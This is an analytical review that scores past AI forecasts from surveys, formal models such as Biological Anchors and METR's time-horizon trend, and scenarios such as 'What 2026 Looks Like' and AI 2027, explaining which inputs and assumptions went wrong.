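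The revenue forecasts are harder to excuse, because they were too low by a factor of almost two over a single year. The survey had given respondents a starting total of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, but its figure for OpenAI was outdated, and the correct total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect multiplied the given total by 3.4. Multiplying the correct total by 3.4 would have produced about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold, while many respondents were extending a trend of two- or threefold growth. Extending a trend worked fairly well for benchmarks but failed for revenue because revenue growth sped up.

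Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the true score 87% of the time, but those for revenue contained the true figure only 58% of the time. A tournament is a good way to reveal this kind of overconfidence, which is almost impossible to detect in a debate or a book of predictions.

In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's AI research benchmarks no more accurately than people who expected them later. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they mean little. The AI Digest has repeated the survey for 2026, which isn't over yet.

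### LEAP and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public every month for three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. Most forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

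Repeated surveys can show people changing their minds. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, a summary of the panel's spring 2026 survey, reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. One wave, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, asked whether AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in abilities. Such questions come closer to testing a mechanism than questions about another benchmark, although participants still choose their own methods.

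The writer Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and checked how everyone was doing in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but were still too slow. These are some of the forecasts:

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
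|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming), end of 2026 | Averages well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July |

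The length of task is METR's "time horizon", measured by how long a skilled person would need.

Not all of Todd's forecasts were too low. A prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

Todd says company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. But eighteen months is three times the forecast, and picking statements out of interviews is a less strict test than scoring probabilities on a fixed list of questions.

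The FrontierMath forecasts also depended heavily on who took part. The AI Digest's respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, a relative optimist on the LEAP panel, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The gap between the two groups is large enough that it would be a mistake to treat either group's median as the view of forecasters in general.

### Was mathematics a break in the trend?

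Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also misjudged how steady progress would appear in test scores. If abilities improve at a constant rate, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

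A common way to allow for this is to convert a score p into its log-odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which also takes account of the fact that scores can't pass 100%. For FrontierMath this gives:

| Date | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024, before o3 | 2% | −3.9 |
| Late 2024, after o3 | 24% | −1.2 |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

A straight line through the 2% and the 40.7% would have predicted about 90% for September 2026, close to the actual 94%. On this reading, 2026 continued a fast trend that most people misread. But a line that starts after o3 would have predicted only about 55%, which would make 2026 a sharp acceleration. Which reading is right depends on whether o3 belongs to the trend or was a one-off jump, and four scores are too few to decide. The 24% also comes from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch AI measured a lower score for o3. Anyone joining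 LEAP in August 2025 also didn't have the score from the end of that year, but even the slower line is well above 32%.

For open problems, by contrast, forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each. Their median answer was about 2054. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October, according to Todd, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

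This was about 28 years ahead of the researchers' median, but it doesn't meet AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity because a survey answer is an opinion, not a measured trend. It looks more like the threshold effect that airplanes had on the record for Atlantic crossings. A forecaster could have used the FrontierMath curve to predict that AI would soon answer nearly all the test's questions, but not whether a program that did so could also prove new theorems. Todd made a reasonable but incorrect causal guess that there would be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and original mathematics.

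Few people guessed otherwise. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Because Todd went looking for people who had been right, this one success is little evidence of how accurate Schmidt's other predictions have been.

### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest's 2025 survey, also tried to forecast more than test scores. In January 2026, Cotra chose five tasks that AI seemed to have about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that it seemed to have about a 20% chance of managing. Cotra reviewed AI's progress on these tasks in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

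Two of the easier tasks were done. AI had beaten a Pokémon game about as well as a typical ten-year-old, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. AI could probably make a simple story game too. A four-minute film with a coherent plot seemed likely by December, but it was unclear whether AI could organize a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI was still far from organizing a wedding, and it had not made a festival-quality film or an excellent text game, or played a new card game at an expert level. Cotra thought that AI had completed the fifth, writing a paper for a top mathematics journal, "in spirit", because it had proved publishable results even if it might not explain them well enough.

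Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. The number of milestones reached does not clearly show this on its own, because the probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace, and Cotra's results amount to between two and four. The case for faster progress rests mainly on mathematics and on Cotra's separate forecast for software. In January, Cotra predicted that METR's longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that already looked too low.

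Scoring tasks like these also takes judgment. Cotra delegated much of the work to two AI models. One of them at first counted the film as done, although the best examples the models could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on what AI will do in the next six to 24 months, partly to find early signs that predict later abilities. Such short-range questions can be scored soon enough for the scores to be useful. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risks, so choosing the most accurate participants would not settle which long-range view to believe. Some of the long-range answers were also inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters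 gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five of the experts answered.

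## AI forecasts from formal models, scored

Forecasters in a tournament can reach a number any way they like, so a miss rarely reveals which of their beliefs was wrong. A formal modeler has to write those beliefs down as inputs, which other people can check long before the forecast itself can be scored. People have already checked inputs to Biological Anchors, the best-known model of when advanced AI will arrive, which Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020.

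### How Biological Anchors works

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford that much. Nobody knew the amount, so Cotra turned to biology for guesses. In simplified form, the main calculation is

training computation = F × H × N,

where F is the number of calculations per second needed to run the AI, N is the number of training examples, and H is the length of each example in seconds. F comes from estimates of the human brain. H matters because an AI that has to plan a day's work may need to practise on examples that last a day. Take 10¹⁶ for F and 10¹³ for N as an illustration. The total is 10²⁹ calculations if an example lasts a second, about 10³⁴ if it lasts a day and about 3 × 10³⁶ if it lasts a year.

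Cotra also used stranger anchors, such as all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The final requirement was a weighted average of the anchors. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so using only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, would barely change the result.

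The most advanced AI of 2020, GPT-3, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train, so the typical requirement was around twelve orders of magnitude away. Effective compute closes the gap as companies spend more, chips get cheaper and algorithms make better use of each calculation. If it grows g-fold every year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes

12 / log₁₀ g years.

Cotra's median date came out at around 2050 (Alexander uses 2053).

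### The input that was wrong

By 2025 Epoch AI had measured how fast these quantities were really growing. John Crox used its figures for a report card on a later version of the model, and Alexander applied the results to Cotra's:

| | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in computing power used | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
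| Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

The 2.8 is the assumed 3.6 divided by the assumed growth factor for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between assumed and measured growth. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms would cut the 22 years to 13.

Counting 22 years from 2020 gives 2042, but the full models give later dates because growth in them doesn't stay constant. In the version Crox examined, for example, the computing power used for the largest training run grew by only about 25% a year after 2029.

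Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a famous 2012 program halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3-fold, reasoning that researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but not at an AI that didn't exist yet. The causal argument was sensible, but the adjustment made the forecast worse, though it explains only about 30% of the error. The rest came from the 16-month figure itself, which measured progress on an easy task. Later research found that algorithms seem to improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest gains.

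Cotra had warned about this input, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". The forecasts of spending and chip prices, which had received more work, were close. They implied huge data centers, which few people expected at the time and companies have since built.

Alexander judges the model's final date against what forecasters believe now, because neither 2053 nor the AI it predicts has arrived. So only the inputs to Biological Anchors have actually failed a test so far.

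### Davidson's feedback loop

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version in which AI helps produce its own successors. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of research tasks. In Davidson's central estimate, going from 1% of tasks to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them takes another four. Automated research then improves algorithms and chips, which raises effective compute further. Investment also jumps once people notice what AI can earn. These changes brought the median forward to 2043.

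The strength of the loop depends heavily on how much progress extra research produces. Crox used a value of 1.25, meaning that doubling research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency, or a 2.4-fold gain. If AI does all the research, that gain is like having 2.4 times as many researchers on the same chips, so each round of improvement is larger than the last, whereas it would be smaller if the value were below 1.

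Crox's 2025 update of Davidson's model put full automation of the economy at around 2030. Epoch's growth figures, to which Alexander attributes the change, explain only part of it. Crox started from an online version of the model that gave 2040, and the new growth rates alone moved that to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³², which on its own moved the date to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and averaging over a range of scenarios, some with slower growth in spending, brought the date back to 2030. Measurements support the faster growth, but the lower computation requirement, which accounts for much of the move to 2030, rests on a guess that the AI of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, within a range of 1% to 10%.

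The feedback has become easier to check this year. In February Alexander thought it had barely begun to have effects. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI doing research probably explained most of the speed-up. Crox's central scenario had the pace barely changing in 2026 and 2027, so even the corrected model seems to have brought in the feedback too late.

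This evidence has a large gap, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Davidson moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting progress to keep accelerating afterwards. A twofold speed-up without a matching increase in chips is evidence against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to hold research back early, though a shortage could still do so later.

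### The critics' record

Yudkowsky argued that before Cotra's forecast could come true, researchers would discover a new approach to AI whose computing needs could not be estimated from the brain's computing power. He also suspected that a vastly larger GPT-3 would level off at about the ability one might expect of a GPT-4.

Forecasters have since moved towards Yudkowsky's shorter timelines, but mostly for a different reason. Alexander finds that the existing approach improved faster than Cotra assumed, and that no new paradigm has replaced it. He still credits Yudkowsky with reasoning that either the existing approach would succeed early or somebody would find a better one.

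One critic of Alexander's assessment replied that reasoning models are exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Someone else answered that letting a model think for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so the gain is small compared with twelve orders of magnitude. Counting computation has remained useful because reasoning models still start out as large networks trained on text. That would not be the case if AI had changed as much as Yudkowsky expected, so his explanation of Cotra's error has been mostly wrong so far, although he was right about its direction.

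The blogger Nostalgebraist had called the model little more than an assumption that Moore's law continues. Nostalgebraist singled out the wrong input, since chip prices turned out to matter little. But the broader complaint was that a seemingly elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and its second example was the forecast of algorithmic progress, which proved wrong.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic objection after Alexander's assessment appeared, and Alexander passed it on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient the algorithms of 2020 were than a brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Even on Cotra's own assumption that algorithms improve 1.3-fold each year, the answer should have changed about 190-fold over twenty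 years. At the assumed growth rate, an error of that size shifts the forecast by about four years. Unlike the misjudged growth rate, this is a flaw in the structure of the model, and nobody seems to have noticed it at the time.

### METR's trend line

METR's time-horizon trend needs no estimate of the brain. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, have an AI attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve for the chance that it succeeds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes this as a logistic curve, which one can write as

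chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. At t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less.

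In March 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that this had possibly sped up to every four months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Extending both rates from there gives:

| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
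|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | About 12 hours (5.3–66) |

The first two estimates come from the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. For all three models, the seven-month line is below the interval and the four-month line is inside it. Growth remained exponential, but it was faster than the rate fitted to six years of data.

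It was unclear at the time which rate to trust. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable causal argument for even faster progress, based on companies greatly expanding training by trial and error. That could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached about two and a quarter hours on the task set METR used then. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Over those months, extending the recent trend would have been more accurate than the causal argument.

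In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The forecast relied mostly on the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised it in case the recent speed-up was real. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By March, Cotra's guess for December was over 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

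METR was also running out of long tasks. Of the 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. By May it was warning that any measured horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Cotra suspects that the concept of a time horizon stops making sense for longer work, because a year-long project is usually many shorter tasks that a team can divide up.

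Changing the tasks also changes the trend. On the new task set, METR's time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. This changed the doubling times by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

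Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. For AI, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as difficult as those that take thirty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could have made the trend look too fast, because the best models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. But the horizon grew from 3.6 minutes to an hour in those two years, doubling about every six months, and then from one hour to roughly twelve in one year. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 is anywhere near right, progress sped up where Fithian's result suggests it should have slowed.

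*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that exponential growth continues on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff asked the models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful.

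### A curve that reaches infinity

In their timelines model for *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used METR's trend to forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any programming task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In the simpler version of the model, they extended the 80% time horizon until it reached the length they thought such a coder would need. Jurkovic put that length at six weeks and Lifland at ten years.

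They gave about 40–45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings add up to only

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, the horizon after t months is

15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6.

This is the same kind of equation as the 1960 population forecast, with infinity in January 2029. (The full model adds a further speed-up from automated research.) Compare it with a steady doubling every 4.5 months:

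| Months after April 2025 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 20 | 5.4 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 | 25 hours | 340 hours |
| 40 | 120 hours | 470,000 hours |
| 45 | 260 hours | Infinite |

The two curves are practically the same for most of the first year. After twenty months, in December 2026, they still differ only by a factor of about two, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of twelve. Most of the warning time will have passed before the data can distinguish the two curves.

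A computational physicist who blogs as titotal made this the center of a long critique in June 2025. METR's series had eleven points, and titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. Titotal also drew six curves, each based on a plausible story about which points to trust, and their dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds did not change the date when the curve reached infinity.

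titotal found mistakes in the code too. Run backwards, it implied that AI research had been going about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3–30%. And in the more elaborate version of the model, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to a benchmark of research tasks but then entered their own dates for when AI would master it.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and colleagues (2025) agreed that many curves fit the data, and paid titotal $500. Fixing the speed-up error delayed the median by nine months. That fix, along with corrections from another critic and some of their own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

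Lifland and colleagues still defended the accelerating curve, and now thought they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. METR's researchers had made the same argument. Lifland and colleagues also expect the skills that matter in very long projects, such as planning and catching mistakes, to carry over from one project to the next, which would make later doublings easier.

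In an exchange after the critique, titotal asked what would happen near the end of the curve. The horizon would grow from a thousand years of human work to ten thousand in about five weeks, too short for much new computing power or data to arrive. The argument from infinity shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible, but not that the bend starts at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial somewhere between weeks and months, so the steady curve may be the better guide until then.

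The response also says that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that using both is better than using vibes alone. That seems reasonable for a model whose main use is to expose assumptions. But the model's dates come largely from the judgements people put in, and readers could easily have thought the dates came from the data. The group replaced the model with its AI Futures Model in December 2025.

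### Where the models failed

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, made the criticism of Biological Anchors that has held up best. He argued in 2022 that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs, including the rate of algorithmic progress. He also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did.

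For a rough sense of how much this matters, suppose Cotra had not known the rate of yearly gains and had treated 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold as equally likely. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude would then take 22, 18 or 13 years. The 13-year case, ending in 2033, would have received a third of the probability. The published model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

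Lifland and Jurkovic used ranges for most of their inputs. But they at first assumed that each doubling would take exactly 10% less time than the one before, and only later gave that figure a range, though few other numbers affected the result as much. Their model has a more serious structural problem than Cotra's, because the forecast depends on the choice of curve and the data can't yet show which curve is right. Cotra's basic assumption that AI improves as effective compute grows has mostly worked. One badly estimated input caused most of her model's error, and the stated uncertainty was too narrow to allow for it.

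METR's line has needed the fewest assumptions and has done well, but it could not have predicted the change from a seven-month doubling to a four-month one. Predicting another change would require a theory of what drives the trend. Cotra offers a simple one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), where a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the speed-up from AI research compounds. The forecast depends entirely on that condition, and we can't tell from the curve so far whether it holds.

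## AI forecasts from detailed scenarios, scored

A forecaster can use a curve like METR's to predict how long a task AI will complete in a given year, but not what people will use AI for or how governments will respond. Forecasters write detailed scenarios to try to fill in those gaps. Three well-known scenarios about AI contain enough dated predictions to check, and the period covered by the oldest is almost over.

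### What 2026 was supposed to look like

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given when he wrote 2023, and continued year by year up to 2026. He sometimes kept a step that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of a better one. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

It diverged less than he expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that someone who missed the publication date might take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". (Alexander wrote this while introducing AI 2027, which he had helped Kokotajlo write, so he isn't a neutral judge.) Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with its author. These are some of the main claims:

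| Year in the story | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and earn it back within about a year | Roughly right |
| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | New chip factories ease the shortage | Wrong, the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | Developers run models for longer instead of making them bigger | Mostly right |
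| 2025 | AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Happened in 2022, against people who didn't know they were facing an AI |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful work | Right |
| 2026 | Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | Too low |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four zones, each with its own propaganda and censorship | Wrong |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had mostly asked what the obvious next step would be. Once a program can predict text, people will train it to hold a conversation. Then they will have it write notes to itself while working out an answer, and later have several programs call on each other and check each other's work. This reasoning put chatbots, reasoning models and teams of agents in the right order, though he thinks he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. A growth model could not have made this forecast,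 because an equation for computing power or test scores has no term for any of these steps.

Some of the predicted outcomes came true, but not in the way the scenario described. Kokotajlo expected useful agents to come from training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy. Developers instead trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research. He also expected people to play video games with their assistants, and now thinks he should have done some arithmetic first, because processing video is expensive and would bring in little extra revenue.

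The story missed the sharpest break of the period, which was in mathematics. It never mentions the subject, and in its version of 2025, AIs can't come up with helpful new ideas except by luck. But AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad that year and solved hundreds of important open problems the next. Programming hardly appears in the story either, apart from an assistant that builds a personal website. The story would have prepared readers well for chatbots and agents, but not for agents being best at mathematics and programming.

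The scenario's worst errors were about society. In it, political campaigns and technology companies train AI to shift people's opinions on a huge scale, and it mentions in passing that Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election. Kokotajlo concedes that he was basically wrong about propaganda, though he points out that people who run such operations don't publish their results.

### Easy claims and hard ones

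*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (Spicer, 2025) is the most systematic grading and covers 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. Spicer judged 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. The fully right share fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024.

The annual State of AI Report made 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, nearly all for the following year, and 48% were fully right. Kokotajlo's 54% is slightly higher, although he was looking further ahead. But the State of AI Report set out to make predictions that could clearly fail, while Spicer's list includes claims such as "the hype is building".

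Spicer also rated how hard each claim had been to make, which helps separate foresight from continuing a trend. Claims scored 0 to 2 for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 2 means that experts already agreed and 3 means "speculative but on trend". The average correctness was 1.43, and the average of correctness times difficulty was 3.37. Dividing one by the other gives the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by how correct they were:

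3.37 / 1.43 ≈ 2.4.

So most of the credit came from claims between expert consensus and the existing trend. Every claim Spicer marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3. The same calculation for Isaac Asimov, whose predictions Arb Research graded on this scale, gives about 3.0. Asimov was right much less often, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

These scores are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who soon afterwards published AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Graders also disagree about individual claims. Spicer counted the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier thought some companies had trained one.

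Some of the story's numbers came from Cotra's Biological Anchors model and shared its main error, which was to underestimate how quickly training methods would improve. Kokotajlo assumed somewhat faster progress than Cotra did, with better methods cutting the computation needed to train a large model by a factor of ten between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI later measured a threefold gain per year, which would compound to a factor of about 240 over those five years.

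### The pace of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027, and its AI reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Ten months after publication, the team graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). It concluded that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on pace.

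A pace is the time the story took to reach the current real value, divided by the time reality took to reach it. For example, the story has a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after it begins. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the pace is roughly a third. The authors' figure for valuations was 44%. Over such short periods, shifting the dates by a few weeks changes the result a lot.

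The overall figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. The mean of all the predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would count only once, and this gave 58% to 66%. For example, suppose that five predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and three others, each in its own category, are at 40%. The average over predictions is 77.5%, but the average over categories is 55%.

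The authors had a sensible reason for their choice, since they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. It also gave them a lower score. If the pace since April 2025 stays constant, each average implies different dates for the story's main events:

| Pace | Programming automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the story) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
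| 75% | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 58% | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |

The authors doubted that the pace would stay constant, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. To account for this, they moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

METR's time horizon has two scores because the forecasters shared a graph that mistakenly showed faster growth than their April 2025 model predicted. The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the model gives for a world moving at the speed of the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph. The higher score is the better test of the model, but the lower one is the fairer score for what they told the public, since forecasters who may correct a forecast before grading it have an advantage.

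AI 2027's least accurate forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, the test that looked easiest to predict. The best score was about 72% when AI 2027 was written, and it forecast 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. The AI Digest's respondents, whose forecasts Epoch AI published, also overestimated the score.

Those respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low, but the authors' forecast was close. They predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. They also expect the leader to reach $55 billion a year during 2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in July, so the larger of them must have had at least $50 billion by then.

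"Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the research that improves it, is the hardest quantity to grade. The blog Second Thoughts (2026) called it the most important part of the forecast and noted that the authors had scored its pace at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that progress had not been that slow. The authors had lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025, partly because of a METR trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as the scenario's original starting value. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the authors were wrong about the level of uplift when they wrote the scenario, and the rest of the scenario depends on that variable.

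### Later grades

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as its main figure. The earlier figure was 65%, but the list of predictions had changed since then, so the rise doesn't show that progress sped up. The project had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It had also split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI.

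The forecasts about politics and public opinion were again less accurate than those about technology. In the story's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and buys up computing power, which doesn't seem to have happened. The largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI, though the authors suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it. They were about right that China's best models would be around six months behind, as they found a gap of about seven. But they overestimated how far ahead the leading American company would be. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but in February the authors put the real lead at zero to two months.

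In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. AI 2027 puts uplift at 1.9 by the end of 2026. METR's estimate is very uncertain and doesn't measure quite the same thing, but the scenario no longer looks far off on uplift, its central variable.

The time horizon will be harder to score. On the path that leads to the scenario's dates, AI should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people about three working weeks by the end of 2026, but METR can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The good score of 1.04 also gives little support to the accelerating curve in the scenario's model, because over the first year that curve was almost the same as a steady doubling every four or five months.

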